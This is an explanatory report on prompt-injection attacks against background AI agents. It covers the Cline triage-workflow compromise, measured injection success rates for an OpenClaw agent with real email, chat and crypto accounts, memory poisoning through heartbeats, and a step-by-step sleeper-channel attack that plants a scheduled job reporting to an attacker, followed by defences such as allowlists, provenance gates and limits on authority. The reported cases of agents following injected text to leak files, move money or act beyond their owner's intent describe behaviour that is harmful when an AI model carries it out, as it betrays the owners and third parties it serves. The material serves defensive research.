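Security researcher Adnan Khan discovered this and reported it privately on 1 January 2026. In *Clinejection*, Khan (2026) reports that Claude followed his injected instructions in every attempt on a copy of the repository. Cline did not respond to his report or several further messages. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within about half an hour.

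By then somebody had probably used the flaw. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) reconstructs the attack from public archives. Khan's test copy had been public, and an unknown person apparently found it and reused his wording in an issue on the real repository at 03:51 UTC on 28 January. About five minutes later, the issue had been retitled "user error" and closed. A maintainer who looked at the list the next morning would have had little reason to investigate.

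After Khan's disclosure, Cline tried to replace its publishing credentials but deleted the wrong token for npm, the service that distributes its command-line tool. On 10 February, Khan received an anonymous email whose sender claimed to have working credentials. He passed the warning on to Cline, which replied that it had revoked all the old credentials. On 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish an unauthorised version of the tool. The program was unchanged, but installing it also installed OpenClaw.

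Bargury could not recover the script that the issue pointed to, so the step from the agent's run to the stolen token is an inference, though a strong one. Between 31 January and 3 February, Khan had noticed suspicious failures in the nightly workflow, of a kind that his published tool for altering caches can leave behind. Bargury thinks the attacker was probably a bug hunter, because the same account had tested a New Relic repository that invited people to look for flaws.

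StepSecurity, an outside company that sells security tools for software development, flagged the unauthorised release 14 minutes after publication. Cline published a clean version about eight hours after the bad one. StepSecurity counted about 4,000 downloads, but fewer people may have been affected, because automated systems also download packages and one person may do so more than once.

The harm appears to have been small, although security companies disagree about the risk. StepSecurity called the unwanted OpenClaw installation a persistent backdoor and wrote that OpenClaw set itself up as a background service. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Henrik Plate of Endor Labs rated the overall impact as low, because OpenClaw is not malicious and the installation did not set up or start its background service. Rizwan reports that the attacker took no user data. But the attacker could have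 used the same token to publish malware, and Cline had announced five million installations.

Cline removed its AI triage workflows. It also stopped using shared caches in workflows with publishing credentials, and replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a system that ties each release to a specific workflow run. Rizwan writes that any future automation of this kind will be read-only and unable to run commands. An agent with those limits could still label or summarize an issue for a maintainer to read.

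Other coding agents had similar weaknesses, so the problem went beyond one project's settings. In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan and two researchers from Johns Hopkins University disclosed an attack called "Comment and Control". According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, it worked against agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub that handled comments on repositories. This was again a demonstration by researchers.

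### A test with real email, chat and money

The cases so far show that these attacks can work, but not how often they do. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) measured success rates for an OpenClaw agent on a rented server. They gave it real accounts on Gmail, WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, a folder of invented personal files, and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. Because the researchers controlled the accounts, they could check whether an email had gone out or money had moved.

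The researchers tried to make the agent do five things: find wallet files and email them to a stranger, turn off the server's firewall and automatic updates, run an untrusted program, forward a summary of private email, and transfer cryptocurrency. The attacks arrived in chat groups, emails, local files, web tutorials and code repositories. In emails, files and tutorials, the researchers disguised the instruction for each goal in ten ways, such as adding it to a checklist or falsely claiming it had already been approved. In chat groups, the attacker gave the agent instructions directly. The researchers ran all 169 cases with each of five models.

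Only the chat attacks started the agent without a request from its owner. The table shows the success rates and what started each kind of run, and lists the models from lowest to highest overall rate.

| Route and number of cases | What started the run | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat (15) | The attacker's message | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
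| Email (50) | Owner asked the agent to check and answer recent email | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local file (50) | Owner asked the agent to complete a to-do list | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Web tutorial (50) | Owner asked the agent to follow a tutorial | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Code repository (4) | A coding or set-up task | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All cases (169) | | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

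The chat attacks differed from the others in several ways, so the first row does not isolate the effect of waking an agent. OpenClaw's default setting let anyone in a group give the agent instructions, even someone who had never been approved to message it directly. The software also labelled group messages as coming from the "user", the same label it gave the owner's words, while emails and files arrived as tool results. The model therefore received a plain request that seemed to come from its owner. Zhao and colleagues consider the label one of the main reasons the attacks succeeded. An agent that woke on the same messages but treated them as outside content might have done much better.

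The overall failure rates depend heavily on the mix of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 failed in 18 of 169 cases (10.7%), but 15 of those failures were chat attacks. Without the chat attacks, its failure rate falls to about 2%, while GPT-5.3-Codex still fails in about 20% of the remaining cases. A better model therefore helped considerably with email and files, but not when the software presented a stranger's words as the owner's.

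In the email tests, the agent read messages on request, so the results do not show how it would respond if each email woke it. The tested models are also older than the one in OpenAI's dots, which resisted every email from the company's automated attacker. The 2% for Opus 4.6 on email is a single success, and the repository tests had only four cases per model. The researchers did not run each case repeatedly, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences. They judged success using GPT-5.3 and direct checks of the agent's actions, and acknowledge that GPT-5.3 may be biased, especially because one of the tested models belongs to the same family.

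Zhao and colleagues found that the agent repeatedly trusted unverified people in shared chats and followed malicious instructions mixed into a legitimate task. The second failure can happen when, as in the local-file attacks, the owner asks the agent to complete every item on a to-do list and an attacker has added one. The AttriGuard paper excludes such broad requests from the protection it claims. Yet Opus 4.6 resisted all 50 local-file attacks and GLM-5 resisted only half, so a model can sometimes recognise that an item doesn't belong even when the request is broad.

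The researchers then added two layers of defence. The first searches incoming text for known signs of injection, such as a request to ignore earlier instructions, before the model reads it. The second checks each tool call before it runs and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, depending on which tool it uses and what it would do. For example, it allows a command that lists files but not one that sends a password to an outside address.

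With this defence, none of the 169 attacks on GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded, compared with 27.2% without it. The researchers tested the defence only on that model. They had also added seven rules for the sensitive resources in their own set-up, such as the wallet, and reran the same attacks, so the result doesn't show how the defence would perform against an attacker who knew the rules and could look for a gap.

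The defence rarely interrupted ordinary work. Across 123 harmless tasks, the system held eight of the agent's 899 tool calls for review and blocked one. Zhao and colleagues warn that this rate could rise with stricter rules or more sensitive resources, because their rules did not cover many of the tools in these tasks.

Even a low rate of held calls matters more when nobody is present to approve them. The eight held calls could have affected up to eight tasks, about 6.5% of the total. An owner at her desk could approve each one in a moment, but at night the agent would have to wait or continue without that step. The zero success rate also counts attacks held for review as stopped, so it depends on the reviewer later rejecting them.

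## What happens when an agent reads in the background and acts later?

Suppose the attacker who controls the supplier's mailbox sends the workshop an email with no hidden passage, saying that the supplier has changed banks and giving a new account number. The agent reads it during a heartbeat at two in the morning, decides that nothing is urgent, and saves the number. Three weeks later the owner, at her desk, asks the agent to pay the supplier's latest invoice. The agent reports that it has paid the right amount to the right supplier, but doesn't mention that the account number came from an email she never read.

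Her presence helps less here than when she asks for a summary of the email, because the payment she sees matches her request. To catch the fraud, she would have to ask where the account number came from, and the agent may no longer have that information.

### A conversation the owner sees only in part

In March 2026, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues published *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*, which tests this kind of delay on the 24 January version of OpenClaw. "Claw" refers to a family of agents that share OpenClaw's basic design.

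In that version, heartbeats ran in the same session as the owner's conversation. A session is the running transcript that the software sends to the model at each step, so anything the agent read in the background could still be in its context window when the owner next typed. The model received the heartbeat's prompt in the same form as a message from the user. By default, the chat window hid this prompt and the tool calls and results that followed. If nothing needed attention, the agent replied with a fixed acknowledgement, which the software also hid.

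The arrangement helps the agent judge which news is worth interrupting its owner for, because the agent knows what she has been discussing. But the arrangement also lets a stranger's text into a conversation that she believes she has read in full.

Text that an agent reads can last in two places. It can stay in the session until a reset, although the software summarises older turns when the transcript grows too long. The agent can also copy it into long-term memory, a set of files that includes MEMORY.md, which OpenClaw loads at the start of each new session. Zhang and colleagues describe the route as exposure, memory and behaviour: the agent reads a false claim, keeps it, and later gives advice based on it.

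### From a forum post to bad advice

The researchers ran their experiments on MissClaw, a private replica they built of Moltbook, a forum similar to Reddit whose members are mostly AI agents. Planting false posts on Moltbook itself would have exposed other people's agents to them, and other members' activity would have interfered with the results. MissClaw has the same programming interface as Moltbook, and each run started with a fresh community.

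The researchers wrote nine false discussions. Three recommended versions of real software with known security flaws. One of these promoted version 3.2.1 of a login library, although version 3.2.2 had fixed the flaw. Another three promoted the riskier of two invented cryptocurrency services, and the last three praised academic papers that do not exist. After the heartbeat, the user asked a related question, such as which version of the library to install. A language model judged whether the answer repeated the bad advice without mentioning the risk, and the researchers checked a sample of its judgements by hand.

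The posts contained only misinformation and no commands for an AI agent, so a filter that looks for injected commands, like the first layer of defence in LivePI, would have nothing to detect. AttriGuard would not help much either, because it leaves false facts in place. The low injection rates of recent models are also little evidence that they would resist this attack, since a model can be good at refusing a stranger's commands and still treat the stranger's false claims as true.

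In the first experiment, the user asked the question straight after the heartbeat, in the same session. The researchers varied whether a moderator or an ordinary member had written the post, and whether all the comments agreed with it or at least one expressed doubt. Agreement in the comments had the larger effect. When at least one comment expressed doubt, the agent gave far fewer misled answers, even if a moderator had written the post.

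All five agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, but each had a different page of personality text. With a moderator's post and unanimous comments, that text changed the rate of misled answers by more than a factor of three. The bold agent gave misled answers in 61% of runs, the cheerful one in 58%, the curious and wise ones in 50%, and the skeptical one in 17%. The paper's headline figure of "up to 61%" is the bold agent's rate, and the average across the five is 47%.

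An attacker can easily fake agreement on a forum by opening several accounts. When emailing the workshop, he can use the supplier's name to gain authority, but an email doesn't usually arrive with approving comments from others. The forum results may therefore overstate how easily one false email would persuade the agent. Zhang and colleagues rate a successful attack as more damaging through email than through social platforms, but this is their worst-case assessment, not a measurement.

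Giving the agent a web search tool for the user's question lowered the average share of misled answers only slightly, from 47% to 44%. The agent could choose whether to search, and it sometimes trusted the forum even after searching. When it had the tool, the bold agent did worse on the cryptocurrency questions, and 92% of its answers were misled, compared with 67% without it. The services in those questions were fictional, so it could not have found an independent account of them.

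### What the agent saves

The second experiment tested whether a false claim could survive into a new session. After the heartbeat, the user chatted with the agent about other things and then, in most runs, asked it to save something to memory. The wording ranged from a casual hint to an explicit instruction. The researchers then started a new session and asked the question there.

The heartbeat had pointed the agent directly to the false post. For a third experiment, the researchers put the post in a feed with 19 harmless ones and kept adding more harmless ones. OpenClaw could also trim old tool results from the context, as it does in ordinary use. The table gives average results for both experiments, all with unanimous comments and a moderator's post.

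| User's request | One post: saved | One post: later misled | One post: misled with web search | Feed: saved | Feed: later misled | Feed: misled with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Jot down anything interesting | 27% | 18% | 11% | 9% | 4% | 4% |
| Save what you learned today | 40% | 24% | 11% | 18% | 11% | 4% |
| Save everything important | 64% | 42% | 22% | 13% | 7% | 4% |
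| Review the session and save useful findings to MEMORY.md | 91% | 76% | 42% | 29% | 18% | 11% |

Agents that weren't asked to save anything kept no notes and gave no misled answers in the new session. They had read the same false posts as the agents in the other rows, so the misled answers in those rows very probably came from the saved notes.

In these tests, the user had to take part without knowing it. She asks the agent to save what it has learned today, thinking of the conversation on her screen, but the agent also saves the forum post it read while she was away. She is present then and again when she asks her question, but neither occasion gives her a reason to think about that post.

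Web search helped more in a new session than in the old one, though not reliably. After the strongest save request, searching reduced misled answers about the cryptocurrency services from 73% to 20%. It reduced them only from 80% to 60% on the software questions, where public security notices gave the right answer.

In the feed, most of the improvement came from the agent saving the false post less often. Nobody had pointed the agent to that post, and it had many others to choose from. After the strongest request, 18% of later answers were still misled. The percentages are consistent with 45 runs in each row. On that count, 18% would be eight runs, and the odd dip after "save everything important" would be a difference of two saved posts.

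The study tested only one small model and nine fixed posts. An attacker who could study the agent and rewrite his post might do better, and a more capable model might check more claims or save fewer of them.

### The missing comparison with on-request reading

Zhang and colleagues argue that when a user asks an agent to look something up, a false claim is likely to come back with a link, so she can check the source and reject the claim. If the agent instead finds the claim during a heartbeat and saves it without the source, it later presents the claim as its own knowledge, and she is more likely to believe it.

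The argument is plausible, but the experiments did not test it, because they included no agents that read the posts at a user's request. The web search results don't test it either, because the agent had already read the false post before it could search. The study also had no human participants, so it can't show whether people trust an answer more when it comes without a link.

The difference between background and on-request reading could be smaller than the argument suggests. Content that the agent fetches on request also enters the session, and a later request to save could copy it into memory without its link. But with on-request reading, the owner has seen the claim once, next to its source, and might remember that it came from a forum. A fair test would give two groups of agents the same post, save request and later question, and change only whether a heartbeat or a user's request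 led them to the post.

### How a note loses its source

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) directly measures, without heartbeats, the loss of sources when a model condenses its experience into short notes. In one example, a web page tells the reader to resume a certain workflow when setting up monitors, and the agent's note describes this as the user's own workflow. The note may contain nothing that looks like an attack, but it gives the web page's suggestion the user's authority.

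Xu and colleagues tested six small open models on cases adapted from AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks. In 96 to 100% of the malicious cases, the models' notes presented outside content as the user's history, an established procedure or something close to a confirmation, even where few of the attacks later succeeded. The models were told to write helpful memories but were not told to track how far they could trust each source, so these figures describe a careless design and do not show that every design must lose track of its sources.

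With the largest of the six models, the agent later carried out the unauthorised action in 49% of the AgentDojo cases. A filter for injected prompts left that figure unchanged. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that change through use, explains why checks at this stage come too late. If an earlier step discarded the source of a retrieved note, a later check can't identify that source from the note's wording.

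Xu and colleagues propose keeping the source in a separate record that the model cannot edit. Each claim in a note then has no more authority than the least trusted source behind it. If a claim q rests on sources o₁ to oₙ, the rule is

authority(q) ≤ min(authority(o₁), …, authority(oₙ))

The software compares this authority with the risk of the action. In the workshop, the note with the new account number would rank as outside content, while a payment would require information the owner had confirmed. The agent could mention the number but could not send money to it based on the note. No unauthorised high-risk action got through in the paper's tests, provided that the source and risk labels were correct. The rule doesn't protect an owner who confirms the false account number.

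An agent can also lose track of where text came from without any memory feature. When a long session approaches the limit of the context window, the software has the model summarise the earlier part, a step called compaction. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) traces an attack through this step to real actions by released coding agents. A memory system saves only selected content, so a developer can add a check at the point of selection, but compaction has to process the whole conversation, and the summary merges the owner's words and a stranger's into one text. This extends the problem to any agent that works long enough to need a summary.

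### What OpenClaw has changed since January

OpenClaw's *fix(heartbeat): prune transcript for HEARTBEAT_OK turns*, a code change addressing an issue of 16 February 2026, deletes a heartbeat from the session transcript when it ends with the standard acknowledgement, an empty reply or a duplicate. Its stated purpose was to keep uninformative exchanges out of the context window. It would also remove a false post if the agent had read it during the heartbeat and found nothing to report. But a heartbeat with a meaningful reply stays in the transcript, and pruning the transcript doesn't remove a note already saved in a memory file.

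On 14 March, a developer added an option to run every heartbeat in a fresh session. OpenClaw said the purpose was to cut costs, since a heartbeat without the conversation's history uses about 2,000 to 5,000 tokens instead of about 100,000. The option also stops background reading from going straight into the owner's conversation. According to the 12 October documentation, the option was off by default and heartbeats still ran in the main session.

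According to the October documentation, OpenClaw also keeps a short record when the agent finds something meaningful during a heartbeat but decides not to notify the owner. It gives the model this record as context when she next writes. The chat history still hides heartbeat prompts and bare acknowledgements, although the underlying transcript may contain them.

OpenClaw can now save material to memory without a user's request. According to its *Dreaming* page, a background process runs at 3 a.m. every day by default and moves selected material from recent notes and conversations into MEMORY.md. According to an earlier version of the page, the process was optional and off by default. In the forum experiments, the agents saved nothing unless the user asked, a protection that a current installation may not have.

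The new process has safeguards that the January version lacked. It does not collect material from heartbeat sessions or scheduled jobs, and it discards any candidate whose recorded origin is untrusted before the model decides what to add. A candidate must also have come up repeatedly in earlier searches of the agent's memory. The page does not explain how the process treats heartbeats that run in the main session, which is the default. The process also accepts notes the agent produced itself. If the agent summarises a forum post in a daily note, the protection depends on whether the software still labels that note as outside content.

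### Sleeper channels

The false account number stays in memory until the owner asks for a payment. In their May 2026 position paper, *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, Narek Maloyan and Dmitry Namiot call this kind of route a sleeper channel. Outside content enters the agent, persists somewhere, and later causes a harmful action without further contact from the attacker.

They classify these attacks along two axes. One is where the content persists:

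- the current conversation
- long-term memory
- a skill, meaning a reusable set of instructions that the agent has written for itself
- a file on the machine
- a scheduled job or other trigger

The other axis is how far the harmful action is from the original reading. The action may happen in the same conversation or in a later one on the same channel. It may happen on a different channel, as when the agent reads a forum and then misleads its owner in a private chat. It may also reach other people, such as the owner's contacts, or happen in a different program. An ordinary prompt injection persists only in the current conversation and acts there. At the other extreme, an agent following a web guide adds a line to a settings file that takes effect when the owner next opens a terminal.

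The classification helps in choosing a defence because each kind of storage needs its own check. For example, starting every heartbeat in a fresh session clears the conversation but leaves memory files and scheduled jobs in place.

Maloyan and Namiot work through one attack in detail, using OpenClaw's source code as of 27 April 2026:

1. The attacker emails the agent a tip about running a daily health check on its system. The tip includes a web address that he controls.
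2. The agent summarises the email in a memory note and keeps the address.
3. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the daily health check from the email.
4. The agent finds the note and creates a scheduled job that reports to the attacker's address.
5. OpenClaw reserves the creation of scheduled jobs for the owner. It accepts this one because the request came from her.
6. The scheduler runs the job every day, and the attacker receives the results.

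The attack needs an installation in which the owner has enabled scheduled jobs and outgoing network connections, which goes beyond the paper's baseline configuration.

In this example, the owner asks for the job herself and remembers the email that gave her the idea, but she hasn't noticed the address. Like the false price in the workshop's spreadsheet, the address is a value the attacker supplies for a task the owner wants done. An agent could therefore use it without obviously ignoring her wishes. It would help if the agent showed her the full address and where it came from before creating the job, but the paper's main defence is a provenance gate outside the model.

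Maloyan and Namiot also ran a small test of the fourth step. They gave a model the owner's request, OpenClaw's standard warning about outside content, and the memory note enclosed in markers. In 19 of 20 trials, the model produced a valid command for a scheduled job that reported to the attacker's address; in the other, it produced an empty result. In a two-stage version, which the paper does not describe in detail, the attack succeeded in 7 of 10 trials.

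The warning was not enough to stop this model in the probe, but there were too few trials to measure the success rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval is about 75% to almost 100% for 19 successes in 20 trials, and about 35% to 93% for 7 in 10. The paper does not name the model. It also reports no trials without the warning, so the warning may have had some effect or none. The 20 single-step trials started with the note already in the model's context. In real use, the agent would first have to save the address and then find the right note days later. Maloyan and Namiot left the full measurement to a later study, with at least 200 runs for each condition and 50 harmless turns between the reading and the request.

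## How can a system decide which messages may wake an agent?

The emails about a daily health check and a new bank account could do harm only because an agent read them. A wake gate is a check outside the model that decides whether a message may start a run. Ordinary code makes the decision, so wording that fools a model doesn't affect it. But the code can check only simple facts, such as the sender, the type of event and the number of earlier messages, and can't tell whether a price list can be trusted.

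A gate that stops a message from starting a run doesn't necessarily keep the message away from the agent. In the workshop, an email from an unknown address would still be in the mailbox, where the agent might find it later through a heartbeat or a search. A system therefore needs separate rules for which messages may start a run and whose text the agent may read during one.

### Who may wake the agent

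With a sender allowlist, the software lets through messages from listed identities and drops all others. Claude Code's channels, as Anthropic documented them on 3 November 2026, are a fairly complete example. A channel is a small program on the user's machine that passes messages from Telegram, Discord, iMessage or a webhook into a Claude Code session that is already open. Each approved channel plugin keeps a list of sender IDs and silently drops messages from anyone else.

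On Telegram and Discord, the user fills the list by pairing. She sends her bot any message, the bot replies with a code, and she approves the code in her own Claude Code session. The plugin then adds her ID to the list. A stranger who obtained a code would still need somebody at her terminal to approve it. On iMessage, messages she sends to herself pass automatically, and she adds other people by phone number or address.

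In its guide to building channels, Anthropic tells developers to check the sender's ID rather than the chat's ID. The two differ in a group chat, and checking the chat's ID would admit messages from everyone in the group. OpenClaw's default setting in the LivePI tests had this weakness.

An installed channel delivers messages only in sessions where the user names it at startup. On Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, an owner of the organisation must also enable channels first. These steps stop a plugin installed for another purpose from sending messages to the agent without the user's knowledge, but they don't check individual messages.

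Some products reject unrestricted triggers by default, so a forgotten setting causes an error instead of letting everything through. Paseo, a tool that can start coding agents on a user's machine, requires every outside trigger to name at least one permitted user. It matches people on Slack and Discord by user ID because a display name is weak proof of identity. Dash0's *Git Hub Agentic Workflow Trigger Spec* describes a similar safeguard, which rejects a GitHub trigger with no restrictions unless its author has explicitly chosen to match everything.

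An allowlist also depends on how well the system can verify a sender's identity. Chat services attach an account ID that the sender can't choose. Email is weaker because a sender can type any address in the "From" line, so a gate has to rely on the mail provider's check that the message came from that address's domain. Webhooks often have no account behind them. Anthropic's sample webhook server reads the sender's name from a request header. Anyone who can reach the server can set that header, so the sample is safe only as long as strangers can't reach it.

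A secret token is stronger, but it can grant more access than waking an agent requires. GitHub Agentic Workflows, a framework for running AI agents on GitHub Actions, lets an outside system such as the issue tracker Jira start an agent by presenting a token. According to GitHub, that token needs permission to change the repository's contents, so anyone who steals it from Jira can change them too.

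The framework screens people by the roles that a project has already assigned them. In June 2026, only people with admin, maintainer or write access could trigger a workflow by default, according to GitHub's *Frontmatter*, a reference page for the framework's settings. A developer could change the list and admit particular bots by name. The GitHub version of Claude Code, which has a similar check on people, also shut out bots unless the developer allowed them, according to Anthropic's *Security*, a guide from November 2025. Bots need this check because many of them repost text that strangers have written. The guide calls the setting that admits people without write access risky and reserves it for workflows with extremely limited permissions, such as labelling issues, whereas Cline's agent had far more freedom.

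### Why a trusted sender can deliver hostile text

An allowlist checks who delivered a message, but somebody else may have written it. If the workshop's owner forwards a customer's complaint to her agent, the complaint passes because it came from her. Jira might start a workflow with a valid token and a description that an angry customer typed. A maintainer might ask an agent to review a stranger's code. Or, as with the timber supplier, an attacker might be using a trusted person's account.

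Text can also arrive after the check. Jha reports in *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* that a collaborator who was not allowed to start Claude could wait for a maintainer to start it and then get new text of his own into the run. The gate correctly approved the maintainer, but the agent also read text the maintainer had never seen.

On channels that relay permission requests, a sender on the list can approve the agent's actions as well as wake it, so Anthropic advises users to list only people they trust to do both.

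### What may wake the agent

Even permitted senders write many messages that an agent should ignore. Trinity, a platform where several agents and people can share a conversation called a room, wakes an agent only when a message mentions it by name. It adds all other messages to the transcript silently, according to *Shared Sessions (Rooms)*, as updated on 17 November 2026. *Mentions, inbox & addressing*, from a similar product called Agent Rooms, notes that a mention can start a run that the agent's owner must pay for. Requiring a mention prevents accidents and saves money, but it does little against an attacker, who can also type the agent's name.

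A loose matching rule can let a message through by accident. GitHub's framework accepts a command such as "/code-review" only as the first word of a comment, according to GitHub's *Triggers*. The rule is looser in *Claude Code Review*, a workflow file from the open-source router project OpenWrt. There, a comment on a proposed code change passes the filter if it contains "/claude" anywhere and its author is an owner, member or collaborator. A collaborator who quoted a stranger's comment containing "/claude" would therefore meet the condition unintentionally. A note in the file describes the permitted authors as users with write access, but a collaborator can lack that access, as Jha's attacker did.

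Developers can also limit which types of event start a workflow. It might run when somebody opens an issue but not when somebody comments on it. Outsiders usually propose code changes from a fork, their own copy of the repository, and GitHub's framework ignores changes from forks by default. The framework can also do a fixed search first and skip the run if, for example, today's report already exists. These checks all happen before any model reads the text.

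If the agent runs only on issues that carry a particular label, a maintainer can read each issue, decide whether to label it, and leave the agent to work through the labelled ones overnight. But the label stays on if the issue's author edits the text afterwards. GitHub's framework can lock an issue while the agent is working on it, mainly to prevent conflicting edits, but the lock doesn't cover the time between labelling and the start of the run.

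A developer can require somebody to approve each run before it starts. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (30 July 2026) reported that GitHub had begun automatically holding suspicious workflow runs in public repositories until an authorised collaborator approved them.

### Whose text a run may read

A maintainer's comment can start a run that reads fifty comments by other people. GitHub's framework therefore has a second filter, which removes items from the results of the agent's GitHub tools before the model receives them. Each item gets a trust level based on its author and whether a maintainer has endorsed it. The table follows GitHub's definitions and recommendations.

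| Minimum level | What the agent can read | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | Code and proposals that the project has accepted | Reviewing or changing code |
| Approved | Also items by owners, members and collaborators | Most workflows |
| Unapproved | Also items by other contributors, including first-time contributors | Sorting community reports |
| None | Also items by people with no connection to the project | Detecting spam |

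A maintainer can raise one item to "approved" by adding a label or, if the developer has enabled it, a thumbs-up. A refusal label overrides an approval label, and the filter always removes items from blocked users.

GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, by the company's research group, explains why the filter looks at authors and not only at wording. Like Zenity, GitHub Next expects attackers to reword their instructions, and it adds that maintainers who filter by wording must keep deciding how many false alarms to tolerate. The filter instead gives every item x a set of tags, I(x), and gives the agent a minimum set, I_min. The agent can read the item only if

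I(x) ⊇ I_min

In a simplified example, accepted code has the tags {unapproved, approved, merged} and a newcomer's comment has only {unapproved}. An agent whose minimum is {unapproved, approved} can read the code but not the comment. The comparison doesn't depend on what the tags mean, so a developer can add another source, such as Jira, by writing a program that tags its items.

A second set of tags is meant to protect secrecy by preventing an agent that has read a private repository from writing to a public one. GitHub Next reported that the framework recorded these tags but did not yet enforce them. It also acknowledged that if an attacker took over a maintainer's account, the attacker's comments would still count as approved.

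By default, the filter requires "approved" content on public repositories and does nothing on private ones, where every item counts as approved anyway. A private repository can still contain outside text, such as a customer's email an employee pasted into an issue. Developers should also check how the triggering text reaches the model, because GitHub's reference describes a filter on tool results, but some of its sample workflows copy the triggering comment directly into the agent's instructions.

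### How often messages may wake the agent

A platform's general limits are usually far too high to protect an agent. GitHub allows 1,500 trigger events per repository every ten seconds, or 540,000 an hour. A developer can set a much lower limit for a particular agent. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* gives the example of five runs per user per hour. At that rate, an attacker could trigger forty runs over an eight-hour night. If each run independently had a 1% chance of following the attacker's instructions, the attacker would have a 33% chance of succeeding at least once. A limit of one run per sender per night would keep that chance at 1%.

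By default, GitHub's framework exempts people with admin, maintainer or write access from this limit, and only those people can start a workflow. The limit therefore restricts nobody unless the developer also lets other people trigger the agent or removes the exemption. Only removing the exemption would slow down an attacker with a maintainer's account.

Per-person limits also fail against someone with many accounts. The framework has an optional daily spending cap, which in June 2026 counted only runs started by the same user. By October, according to a later version of GitHub's *Frontmatter*, it counted every run of the workflow in that repository. An attacker can no longer avoid the cap by switching accounts, but can use up the day's budget and make the agent unavailable to everyone else.

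Limiting how often an agent runs doesn't necessarily limit how many messages it reads. If several events reach a Claude Code channel while the agent is busy, the software delivers them together on the next turn and Claude handles them as a group. One run could therefore include twenty emails, with a stranger's text beside a colleague's. A developer who wants to limit an attacker's attempts has to count messages as well as runs.

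Other limits apply once a run has started. In October, GitHub's framework stopped the agent after 500 turns or 20 minutes by default. These limits contain costs and end runaway jobs, but they don't prevent leaks, because an agent needs only a few turns to read a file and send it out.

Agents can also wake one another. If each run starts three more, the fifth generation contains 3⁵ = 243 runs, bringing the total to 364. GitHub's framework prevents this growth by letting a run start only one other workflow by default. But a chain of single runs can still continue indefinitely, so a system also needs to limit the chain's length. In Trinity, one message from a person can lead to at most eight hand-offs between agents. The agents then stop until a person continues the conversation, which no agent can do on a person's behalf. By default, a room also closes after 200 messages or one week.

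GitHub Actions prevents many loops by ignoring events that a workflow causes with its built-in token. GitHub's *Triggering a workflow* lists exceptions: an explicit request to start another workflow always works, and certain changes to a pull request create a run that waits for approval. GitHub also mentions in release notes that an agent posting as a separate app can wake itself with its own comment. Agent Rooms tells agents never to mention themselves, because this would wake them in a loop. A model can ignore that instruction, whereas Trinity's software stops the chain whatever the model writes.

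### What authority a woken run should have

Microsoft (2026) describes a common setup for AI agents that review code on GitHub, in which a stranger's text goes into the prompt while the agent has access to secrets, files and a command line. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) starts from the same problem.

GitHub's framework deals with this by separating the agent from the actions it requests:

1. The agent runs in a container with read-only access to GitHub and, by default, without the repository's secrets. A firewall blocks websites that the developer hasn't listed.
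2. If the agent wants to post a comment or propose a change, it writes a structured request.
3. An automated check looks for signs of injection, leaked secrets and malicious code.
4. A separate job with limited write access carries out the request, but only if the developer has listed that type of action in advance.

In the workshop, the agent could output a product name and a new price, and an ordinary program could enter them in the spreadsheet, so the agent would need no access to the shared files. However, a developer can switch off most of these protections, and GitHub's *gh aw*, the project's main page, warns that things can go wrong even with careful supervision.

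A woken run should also have its own credentials. Event triggers in Copilot Studio instead use those of the agent's builder. *GitHub Removes PAT Requirement for Agentic Workflows* describes a change that ties an agent's authority to the individual run instead of a personal token. Storage should be separated too. GitHub advises developers not to share writable caches between runs on outsiders' code and runs on protected code, because a shared cache is how the attack on Cline could get from a weak agent to a powerful workflow.

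Starting a fresh session for each run would keep a stranger's text out of the owner's conversation, but Claude Code's channels deliver messages to the session that is already open. This is convenient because Claude has the right files open and remembers the problem, but it also exposes that context to the message. In Trinity, each agent keeps a private session and receives only the part of the shared conversation that it hasn't read.

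The limits can depend on who caused the run. If J is the set of actions that the job needs and S is the set that the sender could properly request, the run gets only

A = J ∩ S

This restates David C's rule about privileges. A might include everything in the job for a message from the owner, but for a message from a supplier it might include proposing a price and exclude reading a customer's file. The software has to enforce the difference. When an outside client joins a Trinity room, the platform instructs the agents to keep internal matters out of the transcript, but this doesn't restrict their access.

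### The supplier's email at each gate

The table shows a reasonable set of rules for the workshop and what happens to the email with the hidden passage.

| Question | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Who sent it? | The address is on the supplier list and the mail provider has verified the domain | The email passes, because the attacker is using the supplier's real account |
| What is it? | The subject contains "price list" | The email passes |
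| What text does the model receive? | A program keeps only the text that a person would see | The program removes the hidden passage, if it recognises the hiding method |
| How often? | One message per supplier each night | The first email passes and later ones wait until morning |
| What may the run do? | Propose prices and send a fixed confirmation to the address on file | The agent can't read the confidential files or write to the attacker |

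The checks on the sender and the type of message both fail here, although they would stop most strangers. Removing invisible text works against this email, but the attacker could put the same instruction in ordinary type at the bottom of the price list. Only the limit on authority reliably stops the theft, and it works even if the model follows the instruction. None of the gates stops a false price, so the workshop still needs its rule about unusually large changes.

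The owner could avoid the attack by taking suppliers off the allowlist. Each price list would then wait until she arrived in the morning and asked the agent to enter it. A quote she sent before doing so might use an old price for oak. She would also have little reason to let messages wake the agent, since suppliers send nearly all the messages it is there to handle.

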